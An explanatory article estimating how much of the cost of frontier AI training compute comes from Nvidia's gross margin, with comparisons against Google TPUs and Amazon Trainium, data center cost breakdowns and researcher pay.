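# How accelerator pricing affects the cost and pace of frontier AI scaling

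## What sets the price of the compute used to train AI?

Companies train AI models on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic used in training and running these models. Nvidia is the largest designer of accelerators. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Nvidia's products supplied more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025. The best-known alternatives are Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue after paying to have its products made. Compute is the largest expense for AI developers, who buy it from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which it has a breakdown.

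Whether AI would have advanced faster if Nvidia had charged less depends on how much of a developer's spending Nvidia's margin made up, and on whether factories could have produced more chips.

### From dollars to training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed. Manufacturers quote a peak speed, but training runs never reach it because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

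Those quantities are enough to estimate the size of a training run. In 2020, OpenAI trained an image model on many Nvidia V100 chips, using the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single chip. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP by multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30%.

Replacing the number of chips with the money that bought them turns this into a spending identity:

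*training compute = money spent on hardware × FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × training time*

The second term, FLOP/s per dollar, is price-performance, which depends on the accelerator's price. Suppose a developer has $1 billion for H100s, which Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000 each. That buys about 29,000 chips. Each peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation a 90-day run performs about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At half the price, the developer could use twice the compute for the same budget, finish the original run in 45 days, or do it in 90 days and keep $500 million. The identity does not determine which of these would happen, or whether another 29,000 chips would be available.

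Chip prices leave out servers, networking and buildings, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so $1 billion buys fewer chips in practice than in this example. The example also counts the full purchase price of the chips, though one training run uses only a small part of their working life. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. If the $1 billion is spread evenly over four years, the 90-day run accounts for only about $62 million.

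Compute can get cheaper even as the price per chip rises. The H100 cost six times as much as the P100, Nvidia's 2016 flagship, but Epoch AI estimates that it delivered seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Part of that gain came from using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Over the longer run, computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years. Nvidia's margin has therefore not stopped compute from getting cheaper, though it may have kept the price higher than it would otherwise have been.

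Price-performance is only one source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that training compute for the most compute-intensive models since 2018 grew about 4.2-fold a year. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, and training runs used 1.69 times as many chips and lasted 1.53 times as long. Utilisation improved by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, though the data are thin. The number of chips contributed most, and is also what a lower price would affect most directly.

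Frontier training here means training the most capable models of the day, including the experiments that lead up to the final run. Leaving out those experiments would miss most of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but Epoch AI has since reported a similar pattern at other developers. A cheaper accelerator would therefore matter more for how many ideas a developer can afford to try than for the cost of a single model's final run.

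### The chain of sellers

Nvidia designs its chips and relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to manufacture them. TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and is an accelerator's most expensive component. They ship it to TSMC, which joins the memory and processor in one package.

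Nvidia then sells the result, often as part of a larger board or tray. Server builders assemble complete machines, and cloud companies install them in data centers and rent out the computing time. Some AI developers own data centers, but many pay a cloud company and never deal with Nvidia's prices directly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024 and rented what it used. Some companies both use computing capacity and sell it. SpaceX, for example, now runs large AI data centers and rents some of the capacity to Google and Anthropic.

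For a developer that rents chips, rental spending divided by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the chip's speed and utilisation gives the compute. In principle, renting twice as many chips for half as long costs the same. The hourly price has to cover the cost of the cloud company's hardware, spread over its working life, as well as buildings, power, staff and profit.

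Every seller in this chain adds a margin, which becomes part of the next seller's costs. TSMC's margin is also large. Its gross profit was 66.4% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. That was slightly lower than in the previous quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to the growing share of chips from TSMC's newest manufacturing process.

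Margins multiply along a supply chain. If TSMC earns its average margin on work that costs it $100, it charges about $298. If Nvidia then earns its own average margin on that $298, the work adds about $1,180 to the price of the finished product, before the server builder and the cloud company add their margins. In practice, firms charge what buyers will pay rather than marking up each part separately. But the example shows why Nvidia's "production cost" is higher than the underlying cost of making an accelerator, because it includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers.

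### Gross margin and rent

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, before research, staff outside production, and tax:

*gross margin = (price − production cost) ÷ price*

Price equals production cost divided by one minus the margin, so each added percentage point of margin raises the price by more than the last. The price is twice the production cost at a 50% margin, four times at 75%, and five times at 80%.

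Nvidia's margin on its B200 chip, considered alone, is roughly 80%. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a selling price above $30,000. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the production cost, packaging for $1,100, and the processor for less than 15%. These estimates come from a model built on public reports and analysts' figures, since Nvidia publishes no such breakdown. They cover only the chip module. Epoch AI notes that they exclude research, software and networking, and that Nvidia sells most chips of this generation inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. Nvidia's accounts are a better guide to margins for the business as a whole.

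In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA took in $115.8 billion, just over twice as much as a year earlier. Its data center business brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%. NVIDIA's products cost about $29 billion to make, which left a gross profit of about $87 billion, a margin of 74.8% under GAAP, the standard American accounting rules. Operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, which left operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

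Buyers still seem willing to pay Nvidia's prices. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November, raised the company's forecast for revenue growth in the fiscal year ending January 2028 from 70% to 75%, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, but this could happen without a cut in chip prices. If prices stayed the same and production costs rose by 13%, the margin would fall to the middle of that range.

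Rent is the part of gross profit above what a seller would need to keep supplying the product. Nvidia has to pay for the design of its next chip out of gross profit, and investors expect a return for the risk that some projects fail. It is hard to say how much of the gross profit this justifies. Operating expenses fell from 10% of revenue a year earlier to 8% now, because the cost of designing a chip does not rise in proportion to sales. But current research spending is a poor measure of the risks Nvidia took years ago, when it was far from clear that this market would exist. Still, operating income is two thirds of revenue, so concluding that little of it is rent would require a very generous allowance for risk.

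Rent can come from market power or scarcity. Market-power rent arises when buyers have few good substitutes and a seller can profit by charging more and selling less than competing firms would. Scarcity rent arises when nobody can expand supply quickly and buyers bid up the price of what is available.

A chip seller can profit from holding back output to raise prices, or from a shortage of memory or factory capacity. An income statement shows only the sum of these profits, but the two sources have nearly opposite implications for the pace of AI. If the seller is holding back output, a lower price goes together with more chips. If memory or factory capacity limits output, a lower price mostly changes who keeps the money.

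### Lower than what, and for whom?

Anyone who claims that Nvidia's margin has slowed AI is comparing the actual price with some lower one, and the choice of that lower price matters a good deal. The table shows what a product that now sells for $100 would sell for under several assumptions. It uses the October quarter's accounts and holds production costs, operating expenses and sales volume fixed.

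| Assumption | Nvidia's gross margin | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 74.8% | $100 |
| Nvidia earns the same gross margin as TSMC | 66.4% | $75 |
| Nvidia earns a 50% gross margin | 50% | $50 |
| Revenue covers production and operating expenses, with no operating profit | 24% | $33 |
| Revenue covers production only | 0% | $25 |

The $25 price follows from the remark that Nvidia charges four times what its chips cost. No company could keep designing accelerators at that price, because it would have no money left for research. At $33 it could pay its engineers but would give investors no reason to fund the next generation. Prices of $50 or $75 are easier to imagine in a market with strong competitors, though they are illustrations, not forecasts. Holding production costs fixed is also an assumption, since TSMC and the memory makers might be able to charge more if Nvidia had to charge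 less.

How much a buyer would save from a cut in Nvidia's prices also depends on how it gets its compute. A company that buys directly from Nvidia would save the full amount, a developer that rents would save only what its cloud company passed on, and Google would save nothing on the computing it does with its own TPUs. A developer that alone gets a discount can buy more chips, if necessary by outbidding its rivals, but a lower price for everyone can't give developers more chips in total unless the industry makes more.

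Testing the claim requires specifying how much more training compute a particular developer, or all developers combined, would have had by a given date if Nvidia had charged a given lower price.

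## How much of the cost of training compute is Nvidia's margin?

Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales as gross profit, but its customers also pay for buildings, generators, cabling, electricity and staff. That profit comes to roughly 30% of the cost of building a data center full of Nvidia chips, and about a third of the yearly cost of owning and running one. For an AI developer that uses only Nvidia chips, it is closer to a fifth of total spending, which also includes pay for researchers and other staff. These shares are rough, and most rely on outside estimates of costs that companies keep private.

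### The chip

Epoch AI added up several smaller estimates to arrive at a cost of about $6,400 to make a B200. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which it gave each uncertain input a range, drew a random value from each range, added up the cost, and repeated the process many times.

The processor consists of two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres each, which TSMC cuts from wafers that cost about $17,000 each. Probably about 60% of the pieces work (the range is 40% to 70%), and a working pair costs roughly $900. The 192 gigabytes of memory cost $14 to $17 a gigabyte. TSMC doesn't publish what it charges for packaging, so Epoch AI estimated TSMC's revenue from the kind of packaging Nvidia uses, took Nvidia's share, and divided that by the 4.5 to 5 million chips of the Blackwell generation (which includes the B200) that it expected Nvidia to ship.

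Failed packages add another $1,000 or so. TSMC can't recover the processor or the memory from a package that fails its test, so the cost of each good chip includes a share of the cost of the failed ones. Epoch AI assumed that between 65% and 95% of packages pass, which puts this share between $420 and $1,700 per good chip. Power components, a circuit board, assembly and final testing account for the last $500 or so.

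Uncertainty about production cost has little effect on the estimated margin, because the selling price is so much higher. At $35,000, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for the B200, a $1,000 error in production cost would change the margin by less than three percentage points. An error in the price would matter somewhat more, since the margin is 79% at $30,000 and 84% at $40,000.

Nvidia's margins on boards and whole racks are probably lower than on the chip alone, but they could still be high. Suppose chips make up 80% of a system's price and earn an 80% margin. The whole system would earn 75% if the other parts earned 55%. In *TPUv7*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) stress that Nvidia earns a margin on the entire system, including its ordinary processors, network switches, memory and cables. Buyers of complete systems therefore probably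 pay close to the company-wide margin of 75%.

### Building a data center

The broker Bernstein estimated that one gigawatt of AI data center capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $35 billion to build, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein based the estimate on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes). Each rack accounts for about $5.9 million of the total, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million is for physical infrastructure.

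GPUs are the largest item, at 39% of the total. Networking takes about 13%, ordinary processors 3%, and storage 1% to 1.5%. Mechanical and electrical systems make up almost a third, including generators and turbines (6%), transformers (5%), backup power supplies (4%) and cooling (4%).

Bernstein put Nvidia's gross profit at about 29% of the total. Its analyst, Stacy Rasgon, described Nvidia's gross margin as about 70%, but 70% of the GPUs' 39% share is only 27%. A 75% margin on the GPUs would give 29%, as would a 70% margin if the figure also covered a little of Nvidia's networking equipment. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

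Bernstein's breakdown also agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's estimate of production cost, although the two use different methods. At 39% of $5.9 million, the GPUs in a rack cost $2.3 million, or about $32,000 each. A gigawatt can power about 5,900 racks, or about 427,000 GPUs. Bernstein estimates that $1.1 billion per gigawatt goes to the factories that make the GPU chips, or about $2,600 per GPU, compared with Epoch AI's $2,000 for the processor and packaging before failures. Bernstein also estimates that memory makers receive roughly $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or $2,300 to $2,800 per GPU, compared with Epoch AI's $2,900.

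The total cost per gigawatt is less settled. Nvidia has put it at $50–60 billion, which Bernstein thinks reflects future generations of hardware. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else. It also gives about $30 billion per gigawatt for the same kind of site, measured against all the power the facility can draw, including cooling and other overheads. Dividing Nvidia's profit per gigawatt of server power by the total cost per gigawatt of facility power overstates Nvidia's share by almost half.

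### Paying for it each year

Construction costs give buildings too much weight, because a building outlasts several generations of chips. A better measure for training is the total cost of ownership, which spreads equipment and buildings over their useful lives and adds power, upkeep and staff. The usual way to spread a purchase is:

*yearly cost = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)*

Here *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *n* is the number of years the asset lasts. Epoch AI modeled a typical one-gigawatt American site that runs on grid power, contains GB200 NVL72 racks and belongs to a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Microsoft or Google). In that model, each $100 spent on servers or networking adds $24 to the yearly cost, and each $100 spent on buildings adds $13.

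*The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that a site like this needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the upfront cost spread over time, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, 60% of it for servers. Electricity costs about $590 million a year, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% of capacity, and another 14% for cooling and other overheads. Bernstein estimates $1.3 billion, assuming 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and full load. On either estimate, electricity adds little to the cost of a computation, though power may still be hard to get.

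Epoch AI's totals and yearly factors imply that servers and networking together cost about $24 billion up front and $5.8 billion a year. Bernstein's breakdown suggests that GPUs account for about two thirds of spending on computing hardware. If the same holds in Epoch AI's model, GPUs cost about $3.9 billion a year, or 46% of the total yearly cost, and Nvidia's gross profit on them is about $2.9 billion a year. That profit is 35% of the yearly cost, compared with 29% of the construction cost.

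Nvidia's share depends on how long the computing equipment lasts. If it lasts three years, Epoch AI's yearly total rises to about $13 billion, and Nvidia's share would be about 40%. If it lasts seven years, the total falls to $7 billion, and the share would be about 31%. The share is higher when the equipment has a shorter life because the yearly cost of hardware rises while the cost of buildings and operations stays the same.

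Chips can keep working long after newer ones have made them poor value, so the right lifetime is partly a guess about future progress. Patel and colleagues give four to five years as the useful economic life of a GPU cluster, compared with 15 years or more for a typical lease on a large data center. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve, about 28% in the first year, rather than setting a fixed lifetime.

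### Why other estimates run from 25% to over 60%

Other estimates of how much cheaper an AI system would be without Nvidia's margin range from 25% to 62%. They differ mostly because they count different things and assume different margins.

If 90% of the server price is gross margin, that margin makes up 62% of the cost of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the generation before Blackwell. Per chip, servers cost $33,800, networking costs about $10,200, and land, buildings, cooling and power cost $5,000, for a total of $49,000. The margin is about $30,400 of that total.

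This works as an upper limit, but a 90% margin is too high. It leaves less than $3,400 per GPU to make the chip and its share of the server, while Cottier and colleagues estimate that manufacturing an H100 alone costs about $5,300. At a 75% margin, the saving falls to 52% of the total. The $5,000 per chip allowed for buildings and power also looks low. An H100 server with eight chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt for non-computing costs would come to around $18,000 per chip, though that estimate is for newer sites. Using it lowers the saving further, to 41%. However, the calculation also leaves out some of the saving by assuming no profit on networking, some of which Nvidia sells.

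The 25% figure is for a Blackwell site that costs about $50 billion per gigawatt, including $34 billion of computing equipment. Nvidia receives $22 billion per gigawatt. If its gross profit were 25% of the total cost, or $12.5 billion, its gross margin would be only 57%. At a 75% gross margin, its gross profit would be $16.5 billion, or 33% of the total cost.

These changes bring the two estimates much closer together, to 33% and 41%. Part of the remaining gap exists because the H100 calculation treats the whole server as if Nvidia had made it, although server builders also buy parts from other companies and add their own profit.

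Accelerators' share of hardware cost also depends on the hardware generation. In Cottier and colleagues' breakdown of final training runs up to 2023, accelerators averaged 44% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, the rest of the server 29%, and networking between servers 17%. Accelerators were therefore about half of the hardware cost, compared with about two thirds in Bernstein's estimate for Blackwell. The comparison is loose because Cottier and colleagues inferred the cost of many servers from the price of a single chip.

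Computing hardware may make up an even larger share of a site's cost with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by Foxconn, which assembles such systems, of up to 3,557 racks per gigawatt at about $9.1 million each. The racks would therefore cost about $32 billion, or 69% of the $47 billion total, compared with 58% for computing hardware in Bernstein's Blackwell estimate. A more expensive rack doesn't necessarily mean more profit for Nvidia, because memory has also become a larger part of the cost of making AI chips.

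### What a lower margin would buy

If a developer spends its savings on more data centers of the same kind, the gain in compute per dollar depends on GPUs' share of total cost, *s*, and the fractional cut in GPU prices, *c*.

*compute per dollar, relative to now = 1 ÷ (1 − s × c)*

The table applies this to a 75% gross margin, with production costs fixed and only GPU prices changing. The cut in GPU price depends only on the margins. The two capital-cost columns also use Bernstein's 39% share, and the last column uses the 46% share of yearly cost from above.

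| Nvidia's gross margin falls to | Cut in GPU price | Cut in capital cost | Compute per dollar of capital cost | Compute per dollar of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37.5% | 15% | 1.17 times | 1.21 times |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 1.24 times | 1.30 times |
| 0% | 75% | 29% | 1.41 times | 1.53 times |

Halving the price of GPUs therefore buys only about a quarter more compute, because each added chip also needs a server and a share of the network and building, none of which has become cheaper. Bernstein's own estimate for racks with custom chips, sold at margins of around 50%, is a saving of about 19%, close to the middle row.

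The zero-margin row shows the most that lower GPU prices alone could achieve. The gain is a one-time 41% to 53%, equal to at most a few months of growth in training compute, which is growing more than fourfold a year.

The maximum gain would be larger if Nvidia also cut its prices for networking equipment and CPUs. Together with GPUs, these make up 55% of the capital cost in Bernstein's estimate. If Nvidia supplied all of them at a 75% margin and then sold them at cost instead, capital cost would fall by 41%, and a dollar would buy 1.7 times as much compute. This overstates the possible gain, because other companies make many of the switches, cables and CPUs in AI data centers.

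A company that has already paid for an empty building and a power connection need only consider the cost of computing hardware when deciding how much to install. GPUs make up about two thirds of that cost, so halving their price would let the company buy about 1.5 times as much hardware for the same money. However, it would soon run out of space or power and would then face the full cost of another site.

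### Adding the researchers

The cost of developing a model also includes staff pay, which cheaper chips don't reduce. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of staff and compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted the contributors to each project, estimated how much of their time it took, and multiplied by typical pay for AI researchers and engineers. To allow for experiments and failed attempts, they assumed total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run.

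Research staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the cost, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because Google's own chips made its hardware cheaper, and partly because its paper listed 941 contributors, whose working time was hard to estimate. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million, but the number of contributors also rose, from 25 to 284, and the staff share changed little.

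These models are old, and the allowance for experiments was probably too small for today's leading developers. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as the final runs of the models it released, so staff would make up a smaller share of the total cost.

Figures from 2025 also suggest that AI developers spend less on staff than on research compute. Epoch AI compiled figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents they published before listing their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, so staff made up 25% of the combined total. At Z.ai the share was 28% in the first half of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs apart from serving customers. Staff therefore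 made up at most 41% of combined spending on research compute and staff, and probably well below that. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of a projection made near the end of the year, so they are less reliable than the Chinese companies' accounts.

Anthropic reported spending $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, with revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up 53%. That share includes the cost of answering customers' requests, which can be a large part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on running its models between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model, compared with $1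 billion on staff.

If compute is 53% of a developer's costs and Nvidia's margin is 35% of the cost of compute, the margin is about 18% of the developer's total costs. Anthropic's real figure must be lower, because it also uses Google's and Amazon's chips.

Staff costs reduce the percentage a developer would save if Nvidia's margin fell, but not necessarily the extra compute it could buy. Suppose a developer spends $27 of every $100 of its research budget on staff and $73 on compute, close to the proportions at MiniMax and Z.ai. If Nvidia's margin fell to 50%, the yearly cost of compute would fall by 23%, and the same research would cost $83. If the developer kept the same staff and spent the $17 it saved on more compute, it would have 1.30 times as much compute as before. If extra experiments needed proportionally more researchers, it could expand staff and compute by a factor of only 1.20.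 The more experiments each researcher can manage, the closer a developer would be to the first case, so AI systems that run experiments themselves should push developers towards it.

### Renting instead of owning

A developer that rents its compute pays the cloud company's profit as well as Nvidia's. Google's TPU is an example of how much a cloud company's margin can add. Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's cost per chip is about 44% below that of a server with Nvidia's GB200, but that an outside customer such as Anthropic saves at most about 30% after Google adds its margin. Those figures imply that Google charges at least 25% more than its cost.

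Suppose a cloud company spends $100 on Nvidia hardware, a building and power, and charges the developer $125. Nvidia's gross profit is still $35, but that is now 28% of what the developer pays. The share would be smaller at public rental prices, which are often much higher. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates of training cost based on those prices were, on average, about twice those based on owning the hardware. They thought the higher estimates overstated what leading developers pay, since most own their hardware or negotiate private deals.

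Whether a developer that rents GPUs gains from lower GPU prices depends on what the cloud company charges. If Nvidia halved its GPU prices, reducing its margin to 50%, the cloud company's cost in this example would fall from $100 to $77. A cloud company that kept its percentage markup would charge $96, a saving of 23% for the developer. If it kept its profit at $25, it would charge $102, a saving of 18%. If customers were already queuing for capacity at $125, it could keep charging that price, which would almost double its profit to $48 and save the developer nothing.

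Long contracts can delay the saving even where cloud companies compete on price. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic agreed to rent 600,000 TPUs from Google for $42 billion, at about $1.60 per chip-hour. At that rate, $42 billion covers five years of continuous use. A developer with a similar fixed-price contract for Nvidia hardware would pay the old price until the contract ended or the cloud company agreed to change it. Until then, it would save only on any new capacity it rented.

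## What do companies that design their own chips pay for compute?

Google pays about $12,000 for each of its TPU v7 chips, while a buyer of Nvidia's GB200, which has a slightly higher rated speed, pays around $37,000 per GPU. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centers, so their costs are the best available evidence of what a company pays for compute when it avoids Nvidia's margin. Chips are only part of the cost of a data center, so the percentage saved on compute is smaller than the percentage saved on chips. If both systems run equally efficiently, custom chips probably cut the cost of training compute by 20% to 50%.

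### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimated how much performance buyers got for each dollar they spent on AI chips from 2023 to 2025. Its 2026 study covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation:

*performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)*

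The average weights each chip by total spending on it, so it mostly follows Nvidia's products. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both.

Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Until mid-2024 it rose by only 6% a year, because most of the money went on H100s, whose price hardly fell. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

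The table gives the values for the last quarter of 2025, with the H100 set to 1. The approximate prices come from Epoch AI's methods for estimating chip sales.

| Chip | Approximate price | Performance per dollar | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $26,000 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion (including H200) |
| Nvidia GB200 | $37,000 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | $43,000 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
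| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

Trainium2 and the TPU v6e accounted for 5% of spending on the chips in the study that quarter, but 11% of the performance sold. The v6e offered 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as the GB300. Nvidia's own chips had improved by slightly more than that, with the GB300 offering 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 had in early 2023.

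### Why the gap overstates the advantage

The prices in the table measure different things. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI used what customers pay. Google and Amazon did not sell their chips in this period, so Epoch AI used what they pay their suppliers. Nvidia's price has to cover chip design and software, while Google and Amazon pay for much of that work separately. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent around $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, so each $1 billion of Google's own engineering costs would have added about 8% to that figure.

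Google still pays another company's margin on its TPUs. It designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom turns this into a detailed design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, and plausibly 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin and $25,000 at 80%, which is roughly Nvidia's margin on the B200 chip alone. Amazon, which owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, does more of the work itself. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Amazon's design partners make much less from Trainium than Broadcom makes from TPUs.

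Margins explain most of the price difference between Google's newer TPU v7 and Nvidia's chips. The v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, compared with about $6,400 for the B200, and its peak speed is about 10% lower than the GB200's. It therefore offers only about 14% more speed per dollar of production cost, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, but 2.5 to 3 times as much speed per dollar of purchase price.

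The older v6e is also cheap partly because Google gave it only two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, where the H100 has five. Memory is a large part of an accelerator's cost, so this saves a lot of money, but it also makes large models harder to run. Even at a 75% margin, the v6e would cost about $7,000 and score 3.4 in the table, well above Blackwell. Patel and colleagues describe it as painful for novices and excellent value for engineers who can divide a model well across many chips.

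The GB300's score also probably overstates its value for training. It costs perhaps 10% to 20% more than the GB200, so its higher score implies about 1.5 times the GB200's peak performance. Most of that increase probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic. According to the chip site xpu.pub, Nvidia intends 4-bit arithmetic for running models and 8-bit arithmetic for training. If the two chips train at the same speed, the GB300 would score about 1.5 or 1.6 for training, slightly below the GB200.

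The cost of everything around the chip narrows the gap further. Bernstein estimated that custom chips would save only 19% of a data center's capital cost. With GPUs at 39% of that cost, switching to the v7 at its price would save about 25% for the same peak speed, if nothing else in the data center became cheaper. Google can't save much on generators and cooling, because the v7 needs about as much power as Blackwell.

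### The cost of useful compute

For training, the relevant cost is that of the operations a system actually performs:

*cost per useful FLOP = hourly cost ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)*

Patel and colleagues compared the cost of a useful FLOP on the TPU v7 and the GB300. They assumed that the GB300 would reach 30% utilisation and that a skilled team could reach 40% on TPUs. On those assumptions, a useful FLOP would cost Google 62% less on a TPU than on a GB300. Anthropic, which rents TPUs at a price that includes Google's margin, would pay 52% less. TPUs would match the GB300's cost per useful FLOP at a utilisation of only 15% for Google and 19% for Anthropic.

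There is some reason to expect higher utilisation on TPUs, because Nvidia calculates its chips' peak speed from a clock rate they can't sustain without drawing too much power. Even in tests designed to run as fast as possible, Blackwell reached only between 70% and 80% of its quoted peak. However, the 30% and 40% utilisation figures are assumptions, not measurements from frontier training runs, and the gap between them accounts for a good part of the estimated saving.

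The next table shows the saving recalculated with the same hourly costs and peak speeds, but with equal utilisation. It also adds the GB200, which is a fairer comparison if the GB300's extra memory and 4-bit speed don't help much with training.

| TPU v7 compared with | Google's saving | Anthropic's saving when renting |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 at 30% utilisation, with the TPU at 40% | 62% | 52% |
| GB300 at the same utilisation | 50% | 37% |
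| GB200 at the same utilisation | 38% | 22% |

Even the 38% estimate for Google assumes savings on more than accelerators. In Epoch AI's model of a data center's yearly cost, saving on accelerators alone would make a useful FLOP only about 23% cheaper. To reach 38%, Google would also have to pay well under half of what Nvidia's customers pay for servers and networking. It probably does pay less, since Nvidia earns a margin on much of this equipment. TPUs also need fewer network switches, because each chip connects directly to six neighbours. Still, a saving of well over half seems rather high.

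In a more recent comparison, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) measured performance instead of assuming it. They ran the same large open model, Qwen3.5, in 8-bit arithmetic on the TPU v7 and Nvidia's B200 and B300, then combined the measured speeds with estimates of what each chip costs a large AI developer that buys its own hardware. At 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second per user, the TPU's cost per token was about 19% lower than the B200's and 34% lower than the B300's. At 20 tokens a second per user, where each chip serves more users at once, it was about 34% and 49% lower.

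The TPU was only about 5% faster than either GPU at the slower setting, so nearly all of its advantage came from its lower hourly cost. The B300 was barely faster than the B200, which supports using the B200, the cheaper of the two, as the comparison for 8-bit work.

These tests measured the cost of running a model, not training one, but they are relevant to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model generates many answers and learns from how well they score. Nvidia still beat the TPU in some tests. It kept its lead in 4-bit arithmetic, though at some loss of quality. Its GB300 racks were also about 30% better value at medium response times when separate chips were used to process the prompt and generate the answer. Google uses this technique internally, but its software for outside customers was not yet as advanced.

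The main figures for Trainium come from Amazon. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy said that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, which means the same work costs about 23% less. This is far below the 4.4-fold advantage over the H100 in Epoch AI's chip comparison. Amazon has an incentive to present its chips favourably, so the modest claim suggests that most of the difference in chip prices does not reach customers as cheaper compute.

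Jassy also said that Trainium3 is 30% to 40% better than Trainium2. If the original comparison was with the H100, Trainium3 would offer roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times the H100's price-performance, about the same gain Nvidia's customers got from the GB200. Amazon may therefore only be keeping pace with Nvidia.

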